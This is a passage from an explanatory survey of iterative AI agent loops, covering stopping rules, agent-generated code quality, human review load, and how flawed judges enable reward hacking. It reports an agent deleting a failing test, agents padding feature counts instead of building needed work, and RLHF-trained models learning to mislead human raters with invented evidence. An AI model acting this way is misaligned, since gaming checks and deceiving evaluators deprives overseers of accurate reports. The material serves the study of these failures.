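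To use the rule, a developer has to estimate the rates. The researchers estimated ρ0 and ρ1 from the pattern of repeated verdicts, without knowing which answers were right. To estimate α and β, they used up to 300 pairs of answers from before and after revision, which they had marked right or wrong. They assumed that α and β stay roughly constant, and the rule accounts for only the next revision.

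### Five forced revisions

The main experiment used 500 grade-school mathematics problems. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote, judged and revised the answers, and it judged each version eight times.

Without any revision, 70.0% of the answers were right. That fell to 24.6% after one forced revision of every answer and to 11.6% after five. The researchers' rule reached 72.2% with an average of 0.72 revisions. This was 60.6 percentage points better than five forced revisions and 2.2 points better than none, though the smaller difference could be due to chance.

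The experimenters partly caused the damage by changing numbers or conditions in the copy of the problem that the model used for revision, while the judge saw the original. In one problem, a charge applied every 10 minutes, and the model correctly calculated a total of $75. Its copy for revision said 17 minutes, so it changed the answer to $40, which was reasonable for the altered problem. The judge gave the correct answer four votes out of eight and the wrong one six. A coding agent might make the same kind of mistake if it worked from an outdated copy of the specification, but the experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

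Comparing the rule with five forced revisions also makes it look more valuable than it would be in most loops. A simple loop that stopped once more than half the verdicts were favourable ended with 69.0% of the answers right, one point below no revision. So most of the harm came from revising work the judge had already accepted. A build-and-test loop that stops when its tests pass would avoid that harm without estimating anything.

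Majority acceptance did worse than expected from the measured rates, though. If the eight verdicts were independent, a majority vote would pass about 96% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones. With the measured repair and damage rates, a single round of revising only the rejected answers would raise the share of right answers from 70% to about 76%. The actual loop revised each answer up to five times and produced no gain. The verdicts were probably far from independent, since the same model may misread the same answer in the same way each time. The rejected answers may also have been unusually hard to repair.

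Revision worked much better without the altered problems. The same model had a repair rate of 42.3% and a damage rate of only 2.0%. Five forced revisions raised the share of right answers from 74.0% to 87.5%, while the rule stopped too soon and reached 84.5%. A developer who knew that revisions rarely did damage would have done better to keep revising.

Both settings ended with fewer right answers than the fixed-rate model predicts. Using the first-round rates, it predicts that about 29% of answers to the altered problems would be right after five rounds, but only 11.6% were. In the favourable setting, it predicts 94%, but the result was 87.5%. The repair rate there, measured slightly differently, fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, presumably because the AI fixed the easy errors first. A developer who measures α once and treats it as constant will therefore expect too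 much from later rounds.

The rule also can't predict a sudden change. In the experiment where the share of valid answers peaked after two revisions and then collapsed, the rule finished with 69.3% valid. Stopping every answer after round two would have given 86.7%, but only someone who already knew the results could have chosen that round.

### Keeping the earlier version

The rule can fail badly when the verifier's verdicts carry almost no information. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, so its ρ1 was about 61%. The estimation method put ρ1 at 27% from 120 answers and at 8% from 300, so more data made the estimate worse. Because the estimate was too low, each rejection counted as strong evidence of an error under the rule, and revision continued. The share of right answers fell from 80.3% to 22.3%.

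For such cases, *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* proposes a fallback that needs no estimates of the rates. The loop keeps its earlier version unless a new one gets at least five more favourable verdicts out of eight. This adds a large margin to the rule of keeping the best version so far, so a version with four or more favourable verdicts can never be replaced. In the problem about the charge, the loop would have kept the right answer of $75, which had four favourable verdicts, because the wrong answer had only six.

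The table gives the share of right answers in seven settings. In the four marked with an asterisk, the model revised from an altered copy of the problem.

| Setting | No revision | Five forced revisions | Stopping rule | Keeping the earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, mathematics | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3B, mathematics* | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics* | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
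| Mistral 7B, mathematics* | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 8B, mathematics* | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 7B, harder mathematics | 79.8% | 15.0% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen 7B, use of software tools | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

The fallback prevents large drops, but so would leaving the answers unrevised. It never scored more than two points below the unrevised answers, and it clearly beat them only in the two Qwen 3B settings. The researchers chose the margin of five by trying nine values on these same seven settings, so its results are probably slightly inflated.

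The models were all small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and worked on short problems, so their damage rates can't be applied to an agent that revises a large program with a current model. The practical lesson is to save every version and to measure, on some examples with known answers, how often a revision makes a correct answer wrong.

### When another round costs too much

Even a revision that is more likely to help than harm may not be worth paying for. Suppose a working date parser is worth $20 to the office and a round of revision costs $1. The round has to raise the chance of a right parser by at least five percentage points to pay for itself. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a parser that is right with probability 60% gains six points, so the agent should revise it. One that is right with probability 65% gains four, so the agent should stop. If τ is the smallest gain worth paying for,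 the threshold becomes

(α − τ)/(α + β)

which is 62.5% here, instead of 75%. If α is no larger than τ, no revision is ever worth it.

α was zero for Li's web page with the artificial delay. The agent spent about two thirds of the money on rounds that gained nothing, compressing the same page and measuring it again. Each round cost more than the last because the agent reread a growing transcript. The model that judged whether the goal was met cost another $0.67. The unreachable target caused the waste, since before Li added the delay, the agent had raised the page's score from 35 to 98 on its first try for $0.35.

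A limit of, say, three rounds without a better score would probably have avoided most of the waste. The limit has to allow for a necessary rewrite, though, which may take several rounds to improve the score.

Li argues that developers should see the cost of each round and the progress per dollar while a loop is still running. That would be useful, but past progress can be a poor guide to the next round. Li's agent made all its progress early, and its report that the goal was impossible was much better evidence of what more rounds would achieve than that early success.

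### When the work stops changing

A loop can also stop when its drafts hardly change. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this on a pair of agents, a writer that drafts an answer and a critic that suggests improvements. A separate program turned each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two drafts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so drafts that mean nearly the same thing have a distance near zero. The loop stopped when the distance stayed below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.

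An earlier version of the project claimed a theorem that the drafts must converge. It treated each round as a contraction, a rule that brings any two inputs closer by at least a fixed proportion. Stefan Banach proved that repeating such a rule leads to a single fixed point, a result that further repetition leaves unchanged. But nobody has shown that a language model's revisions are contractions, and the same draft can lead to different revisions on different runs. Shrivastava therefore withdrew the theorem as unsupported. The paper now proves only that the loop stops by its maximum number of rounds, as any loop with such a limit does.

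The measurements show a weaker tendency to settle. Distances fell on average from round to round, but they fell every time in only about 5% of the runs. A single small change could be a fluke, so the loop waits for two in a row.

To compare stopping rules, Shrivastava generated six drafts for each of 60 test questions and worked out where each rule would have stopped. The questions came from HotpotQA and require facts from more than one passage. The agents and the judge that scored the drafts all used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table compares each rule with running all six rounds, which gave an average score of 0.670 out of 1.

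| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| When the drafts stop changing | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| After three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| After the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Several signals, with a judge scoring every draft | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |

Stopping when the drafts settled saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a fixed limit of three rounds saved more. The first draft had the highest average score, so any rule that stopped sooner would have looked good. Shrivastava points out that the questions have short answers, which leave little to improve. For one question, whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the right answer was "no", but the agents' answer grew from 16 words to 162 over four rounds.

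The critic never approved a draft early enough to save a round, so a loop that relied on its approval would always have run the maximum number of rounds. Having a judge score every draft was worse, because the scoring cost far more than the skipped rounds saved. Developers can use an expensive check at the end, but not in every round.

When results are stable, more rounds of the same kind are unlikely to change much, which is a good reason to stop running them but not a reason to accept the work.

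Shrivastava also calculated that picking the highest-scoring draft for each question would give an average of 0.785, and treats the gap of 0.115 as the improvement available to a rule that could recognise the best round. But Shrivastava used the same noisy scores to pick the drafts and to grade them. If all six drafts of an answer were equally good and the judge's random error had a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest of six scores would produce a gap of about that size by chance. Having a second judge score only the chosen drafts could show how much of the gap reflects a real difference in quality.

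## Software that people have to judge

A test compares what a program does with what somebody expected it to do. It rarely shows whether the program has the right features, whether people like using it, or whether other developers will be able to change it. The tests for the British office's date parser could all pass even if the staff also needed to type "next Tuesday" and the parser couldn't read it. They check that the parser returns an error for 29 February 2025, but not that the message helps a typist correct the date. They would also pass if the parser were a single 600-line function that developers were afraid to change.

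A developer who watches typists at work may notice that they need to enter "next Tuesday" as a date, and can then write a test for it in a minute. Noticing the need is harder than writing the test, and a loop that only runs tests includes no one who could notice it.

### A word processor without a ruler

Sam Schillace, a founder of the online word processor Writely, left agents to build a copy of Word, as he described in Microsoft's *How my dev machine built 1,111 word-processing features* (2026). The loop ran for 39 days and 565 sessions, in which the agents made 3,706 commits (saved sets of changes) and wrote about 350,000 lines of code. The code worked and most of Word's features were largely there, but the page had no ruler or margin controls at the top.

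Schillace's earlier attempts had failed in other ways. One grew to 150,000 lines without becoming usable. Another had a clean design and 486 passing tests, but only one person could use a document at a time, because he hadn't told the model clearly that he wanted shared editing. Adding shared editing afterwards broke the editor.

The version that ran for 39 days used a loop like Huntley's. In each session, an agent read a file describing the project's state, chose what to build next, built it, tested it and saved the result. A main agent only handed out tasks, each small enough for a fresh agent to finish. Before the run, Schillace spent about an hour producing a 947-line specification of the program's architecture, and he considers that hour the most valuable of the project.

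After 534 sessions, the loop reported 1,111 completed features. Schillace found that many were obscure properties of Word's file format, which the agents had added one at a time and counted separately. The agents had also written tests for code that already worked, and the ratio of test code to program code had reached 4 to 1, against a target of 2 to 1. The ruler had been on the list of possible tasks for 22 consecutive sessions, but no agent had picked it, and after 25 days it still had no code.

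Schillace thinks the agents preferred work that was sure to count. A file property was always available, and it always passed review and added one to the total, while the ruler was harder to define and might fail. Suppose a session on a file property always succeeds and a session on the ruler succeeds 30% of the time. The property then adds one feature per session and the ruler adds 0.3 on average, so an agent that maximizes the count will choose properties as long as any remain. If users value the ruler as much as 50 file properties, the agent is skipping work worth 15 times as much to them on average.

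Nobody has tested this explanation, for instance by running the loop again without the count. There also seems to be a second problem, which better choices from the list would not have fixed. The loop averaged about 14 sessions a day, so 22 sessions were only a day and a half of work. Unless the ruler had been on the list earlier and dropped off, the agents had worked for hundreds of sessions without listing it.

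The agents openly recorded problems in the project file, including trial releases that stayed overdue for a hundred sessions, but the loop had no rule requiring anyone to act on these problems.

Schillace concluded that deciding which work matters was still his job, and he advises anyone who copies the method to plan on making those decisions themselves. He doesn't say whether the agents later built the ruler.

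### What experts see in code that passes its tests

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created the widely used C compiler Clang, reviewed the code and development history of the compiler that Carlini's agents built. He found good design documents and a conventional structure in place from the first major commit. He compared the compiler to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and saw nothing new in it.

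He also thought several design choices served the tests rather than the C language in general. He expected the compiler to do poorly beyond its test suite, and thought its bug reports appeared to confirm this. Outside tests by Zhao and colleagues only partly support him, since the compiler accepted many faulty programs but rarely failed on correct ones. Still, a developer who wants to extend the compiler needs to know which parts to rebuild, which a test score doesn't show.

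Lattner's review is one expert's opinion of one program. METR has compared test results with reviewers' decisions on many pull requests, which are smaller pieces of work. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge, send back or refuse.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Human developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't do its main job correctly.

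METR estimated that a person could fix those four pull requests in 26 minutes each on average, a third of the average time for a whole task. So the agent had done useful work even though nobody could have merged it unchanged. The estimate is rough, because it covers only four pull requests and didn't come from the projects' maintainers.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study, in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones, so some of their rejections of AI work probably also reflected chance or personal taste.

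To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose work the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the pull requests that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their work than they did on the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

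Maintainers objected to more than style. Some of the changes broke other code, and some failed to fix the problem a user had reported.

These figures don't show what the same models could achieve with feedback, because each agent had only one attempt. A human contributor can usually respond to a maintainer's comments and try again. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger ones have appeared since. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was widening as models improved.

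Cognition, which makes a coding agent, has tried to turn maintainers' standards into a reusable check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, its benchmark grades each change with held-out tests and a maintainer's list of criteria, including style and project conventions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the open-source developers who built the tasks spent more than 40 hours on each. At that rate, one person working full-time would need about two years to build 100 tasks.

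### When agents extend their own code

Maintainers care about untidy code partly because somebody will have to change it later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when another agent makes those changes. It contains 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, an agent receives new requirements and the code from the previous stage, but not the earlier conversation.

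In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other programming languages and more complex searches. An agent that designed its first version only for Python has to rewrite much of it or work around it. The agents see the requirements and a few examples, but never the tests.

Orlanski and colleagues measured code quality in two ways. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Erosion* measures how concentrated the program's complexity is in a few complicated functions. They weight each function by its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10.

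Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a complexity of 2 and 16 lines each. The large function weighs 16 × √100 = 160, and the small ones weigh 2 × √16 = 8 each, or 80 together. Erosion is therefore 160/240, or 67%. If an agent adds the next feature to the large function, which grows to a complexity of 20 and 121 lines, erosion rises to 73%. If the agent instead writes the feature as two more small functions, erosion falls to 62.5%.

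Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function in Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the model repeated nearly the same code for each of seven options.

The agents' programs also failed more often as the work went on, passing the tests of their core functions at 64.6% of stages at the start and 35.5% at the end. No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. Bad code may have caused some of the decline, but the later stages may also have been harder. An experimenter could separate the two causes by giving some agents a clean version of the program halfway through.

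For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 34% in those projects and 68% in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 19% and 44%. They also report that erosion grew five times faster per step in the agents' code, but the steps aren't equivalent. An agent's step added a new set of features to a small program, while a step in the open-source projects was the interval between two randomly chosen commits. Some of those projects had up to two million lines, so a single step could hardly change the average.

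Asking for better code helped. The table compares a basic request to solve the problem with one that also listed bad habits to avoid.

| Model | Erosion, basic request | Erosion, with list | Stages solved, basic request | Stages solved, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64% | 42% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 28% | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 21% | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the list, GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's code had less erosion than the average open-source project, although their programs were new and small. GPT-5.5 also solved 11 fewer of the 196 stages. Even with the list, code tended to get worse from stage to stage, though GPT-5.4's improved.

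Quality usually kept falling over the three to eight stages of each problem in these experiments, but that is too few stages to show whether it eventually levels off. Erosion can't exceed 100%, and at the average rise of 2.6 percentage points per stage, it would go from 68% to 100% in about 12 stages. The decline must therefore slow at some point, but by then the code could be very hard to work with.

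The limit from the repair and damage rates, α/(α + β), suggests that regular tidying could keep a program's code from getting steadily messier. For the program's functions, α would be the share of messy ones that an agent cleans up in each round, and β the share of clean ones that it makes messy. If the agents never clean anything up, α is zero and the share of clean functions falls towards zero. If they do, that share could settle at a tolerable level. Schillace recommends including such maintenance in a loop's task list, but he gives no measure of his program's code quality over time. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test separate rounds of tidying.

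### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By the end of the study, it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

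The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change because they apply to a much larger total. The table converts them to counts per 100 pull requests the company had before the goal.

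| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with comments | 39 | about 65 |
| Reviewed by a person, without comments | 50 | about 145 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 100 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, so they hadn't stopped reviewing. But the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, and after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Both measures could easily miss a slow decline, since developers rarely undo a change just because it makes the code harder to extend, and they can't undo a missing feature.

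AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developers, although they went through the same number of review rounds. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds.

Results from other projects are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for those with such signs was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed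 without explicit review.

### Reviewing at intervals

People can't review everything, so they have to choose when to look. Kenny (2026) proposes in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver* that agents run the short cycles of editing and testing, while people control the longer cycles and the standards for judging the product.

In Kenny's design, tests keep the agent from breaking features that already work. To find out what is missing, a separate program sends the product a real request written or approved by a person, as a user would. It records what the product displays and what it actually changes. The agent then fixes the largest gap, adds a test for it and repeats the request. A request to drag the left margin would have immediately exposed the missing ruler in Schillace's word processor, if somebody had thought to include that request.

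Reviewing less often can save a lot of time. A 15-minute review after each of Schillace's 565 sessions would have taken 141 hours, while a half-hour review every day would have taken less than 20.

The best interval depends on how much work an agent can waste before someone notices. Suppose a review costs $50 and a session costs $10. In each session, there is a 2.5% chance that the agent strays onto work nobody wants, and it then continues with that work until the next review. If q is the chance of straying and there is a review every n sessions, the average number of wasted sessions between reviews is

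n − (1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>)/q

| Sessions between reviews | Review cost per session | Wasted work per session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $0.25 | $50.25 |
| 5 | $10.00 | $0.73 | $10.73 |
| 25 | $2.00 | $2.68 | $4.68 |
| 100 | $0.50 | $6.41 | $6.91 |

In this case, reviewing about every 25 sessions costs the least. If each wasted session costs $100 because somebody also has to undo the work that depends on it, the cheapest interval falls to seven sessions.

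A fixed schedule for human approval can be a poor choice because some decisions affect later work much more than others. An obscure file property is easy to discard, but a decision to let only one person edit a document affects almost everything the agents build afterwards. A developer could let the agents add file properties for days but ask them to stop for approval before they settle how documents are stored and shared.

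Agents can also change the standard between reviews. In Lee's experiment, an agent deleted a test that kept failing. Kenny would let agents edit the product and add tests, but not weaken existing tests, alter the approved requests or change the scoring rules. An agent could propose changes that could affect the boundaries of the work, but a person would decide. Kenny also wants the loop to record no score when the test environment is faulty, since an agent might otherwise "repair" code that works.

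Kenny writes from experience and gives no measurements, and none of these studies compares different review intervals on the same project. A team can easily calculate the savings, but it can only guess the chance of straying and the effort of undoing the work until it measures them.

Less frequent reviews also leave more to examine each time. Schillace's agents produced about 9,000 lines of code per day. A person could open the word processor each morning and notice within minutes that the ruler was missing, but could read only a small sample of the new code. The reviewer would therefore need to set aside time to read the parts of the code that later work will depend on most.

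## How errors in human judgement steer a loop

A reviewer who opens the word processor each morning will sometimes misjudge it, and the agents will act on the reviewer's mistakes as well as on the good advice. The harm depends largely on whether the mistakes repeat.

Suppose the British office wants a more helpful error message for typists who enter 29 February 2025. An agent writes several versions, and a manager scores each one. The manager might give the same message six out of ten on Monday and eight on Thursday. This is random error, which varies from one judgement to the next. The manager may also assume that long messages are more helpful and always score them too highly. This is systematic error, which repeats whenever the same feature appears.

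Random error shows up as disagreement when several people judge the same work or one person judges it twice. It probably did so in some of the METR maintainers' merge decisions. An error that everyone shares produces no disagreement, so only other evidence of quality can expose it. Researchers often don't report how much raters disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on training with human feedback, most of which gave no figures for agreement between raters.

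Inconsistent answers can also hide a systematic error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of human ratings and found that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### Picking the best of sixteen

Suppose the agent writes 16 error messages whose real quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a variance of 1. A perfect judge picks the best one, which is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or better than about 96% of such messages.

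Suppose the judge adds a random error to each score, also normal with a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, so the top score is on average 1.77 × √2 = 2.50 above the mean. Only half of the variance in scores comes from quality, so on average only half of the winner's lead does too. The quality of the message the office gets is therefore, on average, 1.25 standard deviations above the mean.

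Averaging the scores of four judges cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, as long as their errors are independent. If v is the variance that remains after averaging, the average quality of the chosen message is

1.77/√(1 + v)

| Judge | Remaining error variance (v) | Average top score | Average quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| One noisy judge | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
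| Mean of four | 0.25 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Mean of sixteen | 0.06 | 1.82 | 1.71 |

Random error therefore slows the loop without reversing its progress. One noisy judge could match the perfect judge's 1.77 by choosing from about 100 messages instead of 16. Averaging the scores of four noisy judges would cut that to about 26 messages, but this still takes about 100 judgements, so it reduces the agent's work and not the judges' total work.

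### A preference that every judge shares

Some systematic errors do no harm. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge who adds the same amount to every score still ranks the work correctly. The manager's liking for long messages is more dangerous because it changes which message ranks first.

Suppose the manager's only error is a liking for length. In each round, the agent writes 16 revisions of the current message. Each revision changes the message's clarity and length by independent, normally distributed amounts with a variance of 1, and the manager's score rises equally with both. The office keeps the revision with the highest score, which on average adds 1.25 units each of clarity and length.

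A little extra length does little harm, but typists stop reading long messages, and the manager doesn't notice that they do. If the harm is 0.08 times the square of the added length, and each round makes the average change, the real quality after t rounds is 1.25t − 0.125t².

| Rounds | Rise in the manager's score | Change in real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | +1.1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | +2.6 |
| 5 | 12.5 | +3.1 |
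| 8 | 20.0 | +2.0 |
| 10 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 30.0 | −3.0 |

After ten rounds the message is no better than the first draft, although its score has risen every round. Sixteen managers with the same preference would choose the same messages, so averaging their scores wouldn't help. If one manager's errors were random instead, clarity would still improve by 1.25 per round, but the length would be about as likely to fall as to rise. Unlike a loop that levels off at α/(α + β), the biased loop makes the message worse in every round after the fifth.

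### When a rare error is very large

The result for the noisy judge assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and don't depend on quality. Under those assumptions, choosing from more messages always helps. It may not help if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution.

A judge could be perfect except that, on average once in 1,000 judgements, they overrate a message by a random amount far larger than any real difference between messages. The overrated message then wins, even though its quality is only average.

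| Messages to choose from | Chance of no huge error | Average quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.02 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for training. When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score while its work is no better than before training, even if the developers penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour. The automated judges measured in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the danger may not apply to current judges of that type.

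The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The judge in the table produces the weak form. The strong form can occur when a judge makes the largest errors on the worst work. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which maximising the measure minimises the real goal.

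### A learned judge under pressure

Measuring these effects with people is expensive because it takes a great many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They treated this model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the true standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of those pairs to serve as imperfect judges.

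In one set of experiments, a language model wrote n answers and a small judge picked its favourite. The language model stayed fixed. As n grew, the true quality of the chosen answers rose and then fell, and its change from the starting level fitted the formula

R = d(g − hd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selection moves from the model's ordinary answers, g is the initial rate of gain, and h is how quickly the harm grows. The biased manager's loop has the same form, with rounds in place of d. Quality peaks at d = g/2h and returns to its starting level at d = g/h. For example, if quality peaked at 16 answers, it would return there at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

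Random mistakes in the labels can't explain the fall, because the large model always labelled the answer it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues think the fall happened mainly because strong selection favours answers unlike those the small judge learned from. If longer answers are better in all its examples, a judge may learn to prefer length even where extra length no longer helps. Larger judges and judges trained on more examples did better under strong selection.

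Quality also rose and then fell when they trained the language model against the small judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern with methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

The rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under fairly mild conditions, that as n grows, picking the best of n either steadily improves results, steadily worsens them, or changes direction once. There is still no simple formula for how much human data a judge needs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no explicit law for it. Their experiments also leave out any difference between the large model's judgements and those of real people, so they could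 understate the problem in practice.

### Model judges in loops without training

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) directly compared a model judge with people in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored an essay and suggested changes, a second copy rewrote it, and the two repeated this for five rounds. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see, which gave 92 series of essays for each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three people graded each essay on the same written criteria as the model judge, and nobody graded two essays from the same series.

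With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The people and the judge agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising after one round or fell in the last few. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores for its later essays rose as well.

The judge's access to the conversation seems to have affected its scores. Another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay alone gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues always used the same model for both roles, so they didn't test whether a different model would have judged better.

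Selection alone can produce a similar gap in programming. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judge them without running them. With one solution per problem, the model approved about 47% of the solutions, and 27% passed hidden tests. When the model picked its favourite of 16, it approved about 88% of its picks, but only 29% passed. Some problems may have had no correct solution among the 16 for any judge to find. Even so, a developer relying on the approval rate would have concluded that the programs had improved greatly.

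The gap can also appear when agents revise instructions instead of answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running loops in which one model rewrote another's instructions and a model judge scored the results. Wahi reports that in one case the judge went from accepting 23.1% of explanations to accepting 80.0% because the new instructions copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects. This is one engineer's field report, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

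### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The results below come from training, which gives a model many more chances to find a judge's weaknesses than a loop with a fixed model does, so they may exaggerate what happens in such a loop. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a stand-in for human raters rewards the model's answers. For questions about long stories, they used two reward models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed a problem's two simplest tests, because people checking such programs had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

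Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer about the stories, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed the share of work that was correct. The table gives the false acceptance rate, ρ0, for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
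|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

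In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the original paper's training. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

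Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using full stories, a newer Llama model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gap between reward and accuracy disappeared. When they used the newer model with shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur, so the shortened stories alone can't explain that pattern. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two training set-ups.

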